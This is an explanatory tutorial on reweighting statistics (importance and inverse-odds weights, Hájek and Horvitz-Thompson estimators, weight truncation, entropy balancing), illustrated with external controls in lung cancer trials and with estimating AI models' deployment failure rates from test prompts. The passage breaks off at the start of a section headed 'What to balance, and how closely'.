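# Reweighting evidence from one population to another: from external controls in clinical trials to AI evaluations and deployment logs

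## The problem: outcomes from one population, a question about another

Reweighting is a statistical method for answering a question about one group with outcomes measured in another. The analyst has records of how the two groups differ, for example in age or stage of disease. The analyst gives more weight to records typical of the group in question and less to those rare in it, then uses the weighted average to estimate an average that nobody could measure directly. Clinical researchers use the method to compare a trial's patients with patients from outside the trial. AI researchers have begun to use it to study whether a model's test results hold for the people who will use the model.

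The lung cancer trial CALGB 9633 shows why a trial might need such help. It compared chemotherapy with observation alone after surgery for an early stage of non-small-cell lung cancer. Recruitment was slow, and the trial enrolled 335 patients, too few for a reliable answer. The National Cancer Database, a large US registry, holds records of many patients who could serve as extra controls. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Selective Borrowing in Hybrid Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its running example, with 11,700 potential controls from the registry. The original records are not public, so its worked analysis uses synthetic data that mimic them. Adding all 11,700 patients to the control group would be reckless, because they outnumber the trial's patients by about 35 to 1, and if they are older or sicker, the chemotherapy will look better than it is.

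In *Efficacy outcomes between tarlatamab and real-world physicians’ choice of therapies*, researchers built the entire control arm for DeLLphi-301, a trial of the drug tarlatamab in small-cell lung cancer, from the electronic health records of about 280 US cancer clinics. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons for such designs: rare diseases have few patients, a placebo can be unethical when the disease is severe, and trials are slow and expensive. It distinguishes single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new treatment and all the comparison patients are external controls (patients from outside the trial), from hybrid trials, which add external controls to the trial's own randomized control group. CALGB 9633 with registry patients is a hybrid trial.

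A company has a similar problem when it tests a language model before release by running it on a set of prompts and grading the answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), written at OpenAI, describes the usual test prompts as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and prompts taken from real use because they are difficult or adversarial. These prompts are useful for stress-testing a model but poor for estimating how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, which the company also needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

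*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a text-similarity measure, the benchmark prompts score about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. Most of the real queries in that sample are ordinary, though, so the second score doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble the malicious requests that real users send.

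The registry and the test set present much the same problem. The analyst has covariates (features recorded before the outcome) for both populations, such as age and tumor size for patients, or subject and language for prompts. Outcomes come from only one population, or mostly from one in a hybrid trial.

The two cases also differ. A trial statistician wants a treatment effect, the gap between how patients fare with the treatment and how the same patients would have fared without it, whereas an AI evaluator wants a single average, the failure rate. Unlike a doctor, the evaluator can also produce new outcomes at will by running the model on more prompts. An evaluator who has a sample of real prompts can run the model on them directly, so weighting is useful mainly when grading the answers is expensive. Oncologists also have a fair idea of what predicts survival, but a prompt is free text, and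 someone has to decide what its covariates are.

### The terms

The *source population* is the one with measured outcomes, such as the registry patients. The *target population* is the one the analyst wants to draw a conclusion about, such as the patients eligible for CALGB 9633.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity to be estimated, and its definition includes the population it is averaged over. In the tutorial by Zhu and colleagues, it is how much chemotherapy changes the probability of surviving three years, averaged over the trial population. Borrowing data from registry patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the estimand. For a predictive model, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) defines the estimand as the *target risk*, the average loss a fixed model would have in the target population. This definition uses only the model's errors, so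 the model can be any black box.

*Covariate shift* means that the source and target have different mixes of covariates but the same distribution of outcomes at any given covariate values. For example, registry patients may be older than trial patients, while a 70-year-old with a given tumor has the same prospects in either group. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this definition to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Trial statisticians often use the term for the difference in covariates alone.

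*Conditional shift* means that outcomes differ between source and target even when the recorded covariates are the same. Trial statisticians call it outcome drift or hidden bias. CALGB 9633 recorded each patient's ECOG performance status, a score for how well the patient copes with daily life, but the registry did not. If the registry patients were frailer than trial patients of the same age and tumor size, they would die sooner, and weighting by age and tumor size would not correct for the difference.

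Conditional shift is unusually easy to isolate in AI systems, because an evaluator can hold the prompts fixed. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the programming interface (API) that evaluators generally use and the chat window that the public uses. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. Whatever the cause, reweighting the prompts could not remove the gap, because the prompts were already the same.

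*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every covariate value found in the target also has a positive chance of appearing in the source. If a trial enrolled patients with tumors smaller than 3 cm and the registry cohort had none, overlap would fail for those patients. A hybrid trial could still use its own randomized controls there, but a single-arm trial would have no control data for these patients.

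### The formula and its two assumptions

Write $X$ for the covariates and $Y$ for the outcome, with subscripts $S$ and $T$ for averages over the source and the target. The source outcome regression, $m(x)$, is the average outcome among source records whose covariates equal $x$. The target mean is then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y]=\mathbb{E}_T[m(X)],\qquad m(x)=\mathbb{E}_S[Y\mid X=x].$$

In words: learn from the source how outcomes depend on covariates, then average those predictions over the covariates of the target.

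Suppose a test set is 80% coding prompts and 20% medical prompts, and the model fails on 2% of the coding prompts and 10% of the medical ones. Its failure rate on the test is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If real users send 30% coding prompts and 70% medical ones, and the model fails on each type at the same rate as in the test, its failure rate in use is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, more than double the test figure.

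The formula rests on two assumptions. The target mean always equals the target's *own* outcome regression averaged over the target's covariates, but the analyst has no target outcomes to fit that regression with. The first assumption, *stable outcomes given covariates* (no conditional shift), lets the analyst use the source regression instead. The second, overlap, ensures that the source regression is defined at every covariate value that occurs in the target; if the test set had no medical prompts, for example, there would be no 10% to plug in.

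Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, also give the formula in a second form, which leads to weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y]=\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)\,Y],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

The importance weight $w(x)$ is the frequency of a covariate value in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the example, each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each medical prompt gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the weighted failure rate is again 7.6%. An analyst can easily calculate the weights for two categories, but has to estimate them when there are twenty covariates, some of them continuous.

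How much stability the formula needs depends on the estimand. For an average outcome, it is enough that the two populations have the same average outcome at each covariate value. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) point out that this is not enough for estimating a prediction model's squared error. Outcomes could have the same average in both populations but vary more in the target, which would make the model's errors larger there. They therefore assume that the whole distribution of outcomes at given covariates is the same. Their result holds even for a badly specified model, because the assumption is about the populations, not the model.

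The requirement can be weaker for a treatment effect. Patients in the target population may do worse overall than trial patients of the same age, as long as the treatment helps both groups equally. Boughdiri and colleagues develop this weaker requirement for a wide class of effect measures, but their approach needs untreated outcomes from the target population. These are available if, for example, the treatment is not yet in use there.

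Stability is harder to check than overlap. Overlap can be checked at least partly from the covariates, but stability is not directly testable when the target has no outcomes (Ulichney and Coston), so the argument for it has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. In *Improving randomized controlled trial analysis via data-adaptive borrowing*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that stability holds for external controls when the recorded covariates capture every predictor of the outcome that is correlated with the data source. They relate this condition to five concerns that the US Food and Drug Administration has raised about external controls. Weights can repair selection bias, in the sense of a different mix of patients. The other four concerns (unmeasured confounding, controls from a different period, poor data quality, and outcomes of doubtful validity) can each break the assumption.

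Choosing suitable records is therefore much of the remedy. According to *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (2021), health-record patients may be suitable for a hybrid control arm if they come from the same period as the trial, meet the same entry criteria, receive the same control treatment, and have their outcomes measured as similarly as possible.

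### Three directions of transport

The formula is the same regardless of which population is convenient and which is important. In practice, evidence is reweighted in three directions.

| Design | Source | Target | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| External controls for a trial | Registry or health-record patients | Trial patients | Average outcome without the new treatment |
| Trial result for a wider population | Trial patients | Patients at large | Treatment effect |
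| AI test for deployment | Test prompts | Users' prompts | Failure rate |

When a trial uses controls from outside, analysts weight those patients so that, as a group, they resemble the trial's patients. Only control outcomes come from another population, because the treated patients come from the trial itself. The conclusion is still about the kind of patient who joined the trial, even if such patients are unusual.

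A health service deciding whether to pay for a treatment may care more about its effect on people outside the trial than on the participants. Trial participants are often unrepresentative of the wider population. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* gives the example of past US HIV trials, in which African-American and Hispanic women and patients over 40 were relatively scarce. To address this, analysts weight the trial's own patients so that they resemble the wider population. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* does this with HPTN 071 (PopART), a trial in Zambia and South Africa, giving more weight to the kinds of participants that population surveys found to be more common. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* weights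 OPTiMISE, a trial of cutting back older patients' blood-pressure drugs, toward a population drawn from primary care records. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) calls the task generalizability when the study population is part of the target population, and transportability when it lies at least partly outside.

Weighting test prompts to resemble deployment is another way to extend a result from a convenient sample to a different population. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive "deployment-weighted scores", which weight each benchmark item by how common its subject or difficulty level is in deployment relative to the benchmark. They define the deployment population as one where outcomes at each subject or difficulty level are the same as on the benchmark, so the score is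 right if real deployment fits that definition. Their experiments on eight benchmarks evaluate a different estimator, accuracy at each subject or difficulty level, so they provide no evidence on whether a reweighted score matches what users later see.

### Which covariates cause bias

Two populations always differ in countless ways, and most of the differences are harmless. The formula shows which are not. Importance weights average to 1 over the source, and it follows that, under the two assumptions,

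$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y]-\mathbb{E}_S[Y]=\operatorname{Cov}_S\big(w(X),\,m(X)\big).$$

The error from using the unweighted source average equals the covariance between the weights and the expected outcomes. In the example it is 7.6% − 3.6%, or 4 percentage points. The error would be zero if the model failed equally often on coding and medical prompts, because $m$ would be constant, or if users sent the same mix of prompts as the test, because every weight would be 1. A covariate therefore causes error only if it is related to the outcome *and* its distribution differs between the populations. Even then the errors can cancel, when the values over-represented in the source don't tend to have higher or lower outcomes. Degtiar and Rose state the same condition for trials, that bias requires enrollment that varies between patients, treatment effects that vary between patients, and a correlation between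 the two.

The meaning of "related to the outcome" depends on what is being carried over to the other population. For borrowed controls, the covariates that matter are those that predict how patients fare without the new treatment. For a treatment effect extended to a wider population, they are the *effect modifiers*, covariates with which the size of the effect varies. Age could strongly predict death and still not modify the effect, if the drug lowered the risk by the same amount at every age.

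Whether baseline risk modifies a treatment's effect depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a treatment cuts everyone's risk of death to a third. The risk falls by 2 percentage points for a patient who started at 3%, and by 20 for one who started at 30%. Baseline risk therefore modifies the difference in risks but not their ratio, which is one third for both patients.

The corresponding idea for a predictive model is the *prediction error modifier*, Steingrimsson and colleagues' term for a covariate that a model's error varies with. In their simulated example, errors grow as a covariate increases, and high values of that covariate are more common in the target. The error measured in the source is therefore lower than the error in the target, even though outcomes depend on the covariate in the same way in both populations. In the coding and medical example, the subject of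 the prompt plays this role.

The PopART researchers used both conditions as a rule, adjusting only for covariates that differed between the trial and the surveys and that they expected to change the effect. Analysts can check for differences in the data, but deciding which covariates change the effect takes judgment, and they can apply the rule only to recorded covariates. An unrecorded covariate that meets both conditions appears as conditional shift. If the registry patients are frailer than the trial's, for example, an analyst with ECOG scores for both groups would see a difference in mix and could correct for it by weighting. Without those scores, the analyst would see patients of the same age with the same tumors dying at different rates.

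## Weights from the odds of belonging to each population

Analysts can't estimate importance weights for patient records by simply counting how often each combination of covariates appears, because few patients share the same age, stage, tumor size and medical history. Instead, they usually combine both samples into one table and estimate the probability that a record with given covariates came from the target. They can do this with logistic regression or any other method that predicts probabilities.

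### From odds to weights

Suppose the table holds $n_S$ source records and $n_T$ target records, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that a record with covariates $x$ belongs to the target. By Bayes' rule,

$$g(x)=\frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_T\,p_T(x)+n_S\,p_S(x)}.$$

The top of the fraction is the number of target records expected at $x$, and the bottom is the number of all records expected there. Dividing $g(x)$ by $1-g(x)$ gives the odds of belonging to the target, and the bottom cancels:

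$$\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\frac{n_T}{n_S}\cdot\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\cdot\frac{n_S}{n_T}.$$

The odds depend partly on how many records the analyst collected from each population, and multiplying by $n_S/n_T$ removes that dependence. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) uses this pooled derivation and corrects for the sample sizes. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* (Hines and Miles, 2025) gives the version for equal sample sizes, where the odds equal the weight without correction.

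Take 100 external controls, of whom 80 have mild disease and 20 severe, and a trial of 200 patients split evenly between the two.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| External controls (source) | 80 | 20 |
| Trial patients (target) | 100 | 100 |
| Odds of belonging to the trial | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weight (odds × 100/200) | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Recovery among external controls | 60% | 20% |

Among the 100 controls, 48 mild and 4 severe patients recover, so the raw mean is 52%. The weighted mean is (48 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5)/100 = 40%, which is the recovery rate of a population that is half mild and half severe. If the treatment did nothing, the trial's patients would also recover at 40%, and comparing them with the raw 52% would make the treatment look harmful.

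The model has to get the probabilities right, and guessing correctly where each record came from doesn't ensure that. In this table, the best guess for every patient is "trial" because both odds are above 1. A classifier judged only on its guesses could therefore ignore severity and produce useless weights.

### One operation, several names

Epidemiologists usually model the probability $p(x)$ of being in the study that measured the outcomes, which is $1-g(x)$, and weight by $(1-p)/p$. They call these inverse odds weights. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the standardized-mortality-ratio weights that make untreated patients resemble treated ones. The two are the same in a single-arm trial with external controls. Every trial patient is treated and no external control is, so the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given the covariates,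 equals the probability of belonging to the trial.

Machine-learning researchers call the same calculation classifier-based density-ratio estimation. *E-valuator* (2025) uses it to distinguish successful AI agent runs from unsuccessful ones while they are still under way. A logistic regression scores the steps taken so far, and correcting its odds for how common each kind of run is gives an estimate of the density ratio. A few hundred example runs were enough in the paper's experiments.

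Inverse probability weights, $1/p$, look like a rival method, but they differ only in the target. Since

$$\frac{1}{p}=1+\frac{1-p}{p},$$

each source record counts once for itself and then for the similar records outside the source. The target is now everyone in the table. In the example, these weights are 2.25 for mild patients and 6 for severe ones, and the weighted mean is 44%, the recovery rate to expect without the new treatment in all 300 patients. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) accordingly ties the choice between the two weights to the population of interest.

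The second target makes sense only if the pooled table represents a real population. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, point out that it does when the trial is nested in a cohort that includes the people who declined to join. When the analyst collects the two samples separately, the mix is arbitrary. For example, downloading another thousand registry records would change the 44%.

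### Dividing by the sample size or by the sum of the weights

An analyst with weights in hand can average the outcomes in two ways:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{HT}}=\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i w_iY_i,\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{Hájek}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Survey statisticians call the first the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and the second the Hájek estimator. The two agree in the example because the weights add up to 100. Suppose the whole registry is 80% mild, so that 0.625 and 2.5 are the correct weights, but the 100 patients drawn from it happen to include 30 severe cases. The weights then add up to 118.75. If every patient recovered, Horvitz-Thompson would give a recovery rate of 119%, while Hájek would give 100%.

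*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives a more extreme example. Ten people all have an outcome of 1. Nine each have an even chance of being observed, and the tenth has a chance of 1 in 100,000. If four of the nine are observed, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the tenth person is also observed, it jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate stays at 1 because the tenth person's large weight is in both the numerator and the denominator.

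The Hájek estimator has a small bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows, but according to *Worth Weighting?* (2017) it often has the smaller mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). It also makes the sample-size correction unnecessary, because any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the raw odds of 1.25 and 5 also give 40%.

*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that Hájek doesn't always improve on Horvitz-Thompson. In the sample with 30 severe cases, at the original recovery rates, Horvitz-Thompson gives 41% and Hájek 35%, against a true value of 40%. For the share of patients who did not recover, Horvitz-Thompson gives 78% and Hájek 65%, against a true value of 60%. The ranking reverses because, according to Khan and Ugander's analysis, Horvitz-Thompson tends to do relatively well when the records most likely to be sampled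 also have the highest outcomes. They propose mixing the two estimators' denominators in proportions tuned to the data.

Dahabreh and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation. They drew a trial from a cohort of 2,000 people, with participation strongly dependent on a covariate that also changed the treatment's effect, and tried to recover the effect among those who stayed out. Their biases and variances imply these mean squared errors:

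| Estimator | 200 in trial | 500 in trial | 1,000 in trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result, unweighted | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Horvitz-Thompson | 4.45 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Hájek | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

With 200 trial patients, weighting removed nearly all of a bias of 0.77 but added so much variance that the typical error grew. The Hájek estimator clearly beat the unweighted estimate only with 1,000 patients, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator never clearly beat it. These conditions were favorable to weighting, because the model for participation was correct by construction.

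The choice of estimator hardly matters when the populations are similar. The same researchers reanalyzed the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which 731 patients with complete records had agreed to randomization and 955 with complete records had declined. For the patients who declined, both estimators gave a ten-year mortality of 18.2% with surgery and 20.1% with medical therapy alone.

### Effective sample size

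The standard summary of what weighting costs in precision is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64. The weighted sample of 100 is roughly as informative as 64 equally weighted patients, because the 20 severe patients carry half the total weight. If only 2 of the 100 controls had been severe, the effective sample size would have been about 8. The formula depends only on the weights, not on the outcomes, so it is a rule of thumb that can overstate or understate the precision of a particular estimate.

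*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) uses the effective share, $n_{\text{eff}}/n_S$. In large samples this approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)^2]$, which falls as the two populations diverge. The paper proves that adding a covariate can never raise this limit. Adjusting for a covariate that differs between the populations but is unrelated to the outcome therefore reduces precision without removing any bias.

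### Estimating the ratio directly

Other methods estimate the density ratio directly, without a classifier. *Kernel mean matching* chooses weights so that the averages of a very rich set of functions of the covariates agree between the weighted source and the target. Entropy balancing, which is popular with trial statisticians, matches only a short list of averages. *KLIEP* (the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) finds the ratio that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the reweighted source distribution.

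*Least-squares importance fitting* minimizes the squared error between a candidate ratio $r(x)$ and the true ratio $w(x)$. That sounds impossible when nobody knows $w$, but expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(r-w)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_S[r^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_T[r]+\text{constant},$$

because the source average of $r\cdot w$ is the target average of $r$. Both remaining terms are averages that the analyst can compute from the two samples. In the example, the method minimizes $0.8a^2+0.2b^2-2(0.5a+0.5b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights for mild and severe patients, and the solution is again 0.625 and 2.5.

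Hines and Miles show that KLIEP, least squares and classification belong to one family of methods, which differ in how heavily they penalize errors at large ratios. In a simulation with 20 covariates and 2,000 training records, they estimated an average outcome whose true value was 1. Fitting a propensity score and inverting it gave a bias of 0.63 with one learning algorithm and 0.82 with another, while the methods that fitted the ratio had biases between 0.03 and 0.27. Least squares generally did worst of the methods that fitted the ratio, possibly because it overfits the largest ratios.

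One of the better methods in the comparison amounts to a classifier, so the result is not an argument against classifiers in general. That method separates the treated records from the full sample, and its odds estimate the required ratio directly. The propensity model separated treated from untreated records, and the researchers then had to invert its output. They also used Horvitz-Thompson averages throughout, and dividing by the sum of the weights instead might have narrowed the gap.

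### Small probabilities and capped weights

Inverting a probability is risky when it is close to zero. Suppose half of the records with certain covariates belong to the source, but the model estimates 49%. The inverse odds rise from 1 to 1.04. If the true figure is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the same one-point error raises the inverse odds from 49 to 99. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, either. Estimates of 1% and 3% are equally far from 2%, but they give inverse odds of 99 and 32, which average 66 instead of 49.

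*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) gives the size of this upward bias for weights of the form $1/p$. If the analyst estimates $p$ from $M$ repeated draws, the relative bias is about $(1-p)/(Mp)$. With 100 draws, that is 1% when $p$ is one half and nearly 50% when $p$ is 0.02. Averaging over more records does not remove the bias. The errors are therefore largest for records that are rare in the source and common in the target, which also have the most influence on the result.

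The common remedy is *truncation*, which caps the weights. With a cap of 2 in the example, each severe patient counts as 2 instead of 2.5. The effective sample size rises from 64 to 73, and the Hájek estimate moves from 40% to 42%. The new estimate is right for a population with 44% severe cases, but not for the target population. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) explains that too little truncation inflates the variance, while too much distorts the population to which the estimate applies.

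Some analysts drop the records with extreme weights instead of capping them. Dropping the severe patients in the example gives 60%, which is correct only for mild patients. The new estimand is easy to state here, but with twenty covariates it can be hard to describe who remains after dropping, or what mix of patients a cap has produced. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) argues that the bias from such trimming is often difficult to quantify. If analysts leave extreme weights alone, however, the normal approximation behind the usual confidence intervals can fail.

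Analysts often set the ceiling on the weights by convention. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* weighted a trial of about 51,000 people to represent 5.7 million Americans, and capped the weights at their 99th percentile. *Investigating Targeting Strategies* proposes using the data to set the ceiling, starting with heavy truncation and loosening it only while the estimate keeps changing by more than its statistical uncertainty.

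*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) also uses a ceiling, studying an estimator that drops every record whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold $B$. To keep the error in the final average to $\varepsilon$, an analyst who estimates the two distributions separately can tolerate an error of about $\varepsilon$ in the target distribution but only $\varepsilon/B$ in the source distribution, the denominator of the ratio. The paper also gives the first end-to-end guarantee for weights from logistic regression, provided that both populations belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions). The guarantee is weak because halving the error multiplies the number of records in the bound by 256, though the bound covers the worst case and real problems may need far fewer.

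Many ratios have no ceiling. If a covariate is normally distributed in both populations, with the same spread but different means, the ratio grows without limit in one direction. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, handle such cases by first comparing the target with a mixture of source and target. In an equal mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 2, because half of the mixture is the target. They estimate the relative ratio, truncate it, and convert it back to the ordinary ratio, with a ceiling that rises as the samples grow. The method needs a lot of data without outcomes. For the least smooth ratios their theory covers, that sample has to grow as the square of the sample with outcomes to guarantee near-optimal accuracy in all cases. There is enough unlabeled text to meet this requirement, but there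 are too few patients with a rare disease.

Even a carefully fitted model can leave the weighted source different from the target. Webster-Clark and colleagues weighted a breast cancer trial of 3,871 women to resemble 46,739 patients in the National Cancer Database. The two groups differed so much in age and in HER2 status, a tumor marker that guides treatment, that the weights had limited ability to balance the other covariates. For some characteristics, the weighted trial's proportion fell outside the range between the trial's original proportion and the registry's.

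## Calibration weights: choosing weights that balance the covariates

Webster-Clark and colleagues modeled membership first, then checked how well the weights balanced the covariates. An analyst who finds poor balance usually revises the model, perhaps by adding an interaction, and checks again. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, calls this cycle tedious and notes that it often ends in poor balance anyway. He proposed that the analyst first list the covariate averages that have to match, then use an algorithm to find weights that make them match exactly. Statisticians call these calibration weights, which are unrelated to the calibration of predicted probabilities.

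Direct balancing also corrects chance differences, which even a perfect membership model does not remove. In the earlier sample with 30 severe cases instead of 20, the Hájek estimate was too low because the correct odds weights gave the severe cases 63% of the total weight. Weights calibrated on severity give these cases exactly half, as in the target, and the estimate equals the true value of 40%.

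### Entropy balancing

Many different sets of weights can produce the same few averages, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. Entropy balancing picks the set closest to equal weights. Let $g(x)$ be the list of functions to balance, such as age, age squared and an indicator for severe disease, and let $\bar g_T$ be their averages in the target. The method gives each source record a share $p_i$ of the total weight by solving

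$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i\in S} p_i\log p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S} p_i\,g(X_i)=\bar g_T,\quad \sum_{i\in S} p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge 0.$$

The objective is the negative entropy of the weights. It is lowest when every share is $1/n_S$, so the solution departs from equal weights only as far as the balance constraints require.

To solve the problem, the analyst attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each balanced average and collects the multipliers in a vector $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero shows that $\log p_i$ is a constant plus $\lambda^\top g(X_i)$, and therefore

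$$p_i=\frac{\exp\{\lambda^\top g(X_i)\}}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp\{\lambda^\top g(X_j)\}},\qquad\text{where }\lambda\text{ solves}\quad \sum_{i\in S}\exp\{\lambda^\top g(X_i)\}\,\{g(X_i)-\bar g_T\}=0.$$

The equation for $\lambda$ is the dual of the original problem. It has one unknown for each balanced average instead of one for each record, so an analyst with 10,000 patients and six averages solves for six numbers. The dual is also convex, and it has at most one solution if no balanced function duplicates the others. Hainmueller's algorithm usually finds the solution within seconds.

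Take 100 source records with a single covariate $X$ that equals 0 for 50 of them, 1 for 30 and 2 for 20. Their mean is 0.7, and the target mean is 1. Writing $t$ for $e^\lambda$, the weights are proportional to $t^X$, and the dual equation becomes

$$50(0-1)+30\,t\,(1-1)+20\,t^2(2-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t^2=2.5.$$

| $X$ | Source records | Weight relative to $X=0$ | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
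| 0 | 50 | 1 | 34% |
| 1 | 30 | 1.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.5 | 34% |

The weighted mean is now 1, and the effective sample size has fallen from 100 to about 87.

### Origins in survey sampling

Survey statisticians developed calibration for a different purpose, to make a sample match the population it was drawn from. A national survey draws its sample with known probabilities, so each respondent's starting weight is one divided by their probability of selection. A census supplies the true totals for age, sex and region, which the weighted sample rarely reproduces exactly. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, changed the starting weights as little as possible while making the weighted totals equal the census totals. They published a better-known version in 1992. Devaud and Tillé (2019) report in *Deville and Särndal's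 calibration* that official statisticians now calibrate almost all of their surveys.

Which balancing weights stay closest to the starting weights depends on how the analyst measures distance. A squared distance makes the adjustment linear in the covariates and can produce negative weights. An entropy distance makes it exponential, which keeps every weight positive but can make some very large. The exponential version includes raking, which adjusts a table to known row and column totals and which Yule used as early as 1912. *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (2019) treats entropy balancing as one case in a wider family of weights that minimize a distance.

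Deville and Särndal proved that the choice of distance makes almost no difference in large surveys. The starting weights in a survey are already right on average, so the adjustment shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. An analyst who moves evidence between populations starts from equal weights, which are wrong for the target population, so the adjustment doesn't shrink with more data. The choice of distance can then matter, though it often doesn't. In the three-value example, a squared distance gives shares of 33%, 34% and 33%, very close to those above. But if the target mean were 1.9, the squared distance would give negative weights to the records at $X=0$.

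### When balanced averages are enough

Multiplying the shares by $n_S$ puts them on the scale of the importance weight $w(x)$, and the exponential form then implies

$$\log w(x)=a+\lambda^\top g(x).$$

Entropy balancing therefore assumes a log-linear density ratio, even though the analyst never writes down a model of membership. Logistic regression on the same functions makes the same assumption, because it models the log odds of membership as linear in $g(x)$ and the density ratio is proportional to those odds. Both methods choose from the same family of weights, but logistic regression uses the coefficients that best predict membership, while entropy balancing uses the ones that balance the averages.

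If the log-linear form is right, the weights converge to the true density ratio and work for any outcome. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved that they also work when the form is wrong, as long as the outcome regression is linear in the balanced functions. The reason takes one line. If $m(x)=\beta_0+\beta^\top g(x)$, then

$$\sum_{i\in S} p_i\,m(X_i)=\beta_0+\beta^\top\sum_{i\in S} p_i\,g(X_i)=\beta_0+\beta^\top\bar g_T=\mathbb{E}_T[m(X)],$$

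apart from sampling error in the target averages. Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of records at $X=0$, 30% at $X=1$ and 50% at $X=2$. The weighted estimate is 30%, which is correct for every target with a mean of 1, whatever its distribution.

If neither condition holds, the estimate can be far off even when balance is exact. Suppose every member of the target has $X=1$, and the outcome always occurs at $X=1$ and never at 0 or 2. The target mean is still 1, so the weights are the same as before. The estimate is 32%, the weighted share of records at $X=1$, but the truth is 100%. The source has 30 records at $X=1$, so overlap holds, and outcomes depend on $X$ in the same way in both populations, so the error comes entirely from balancing only the mean of $X$. If the analyst also required the average of $X^2$ to equal its target value of 1, the only possible weights would put all the weight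 on the 30 records at $X=1$, and the estimate would be 100%.

Sometimes no weights can satisfy the constraints. A weighted average of 0, 1 and 2 can't exceed 2, so a target mean of 2.1 has no solution. A target mean of 1.9 has a solution, but that solution puts 91% of the weight on the 20 records at $X=2$ and cuts the effective sample size to about 24. Hainmueller describes both problems and suggests trimming the largest weights in the second case.

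But a solution can exist without overlap. If the 30 records at $X=1$ were missing, the remaining 70 could still be weighted to average 1, even though none of them would resemble anyone in the target.

### What to balance, and how closely

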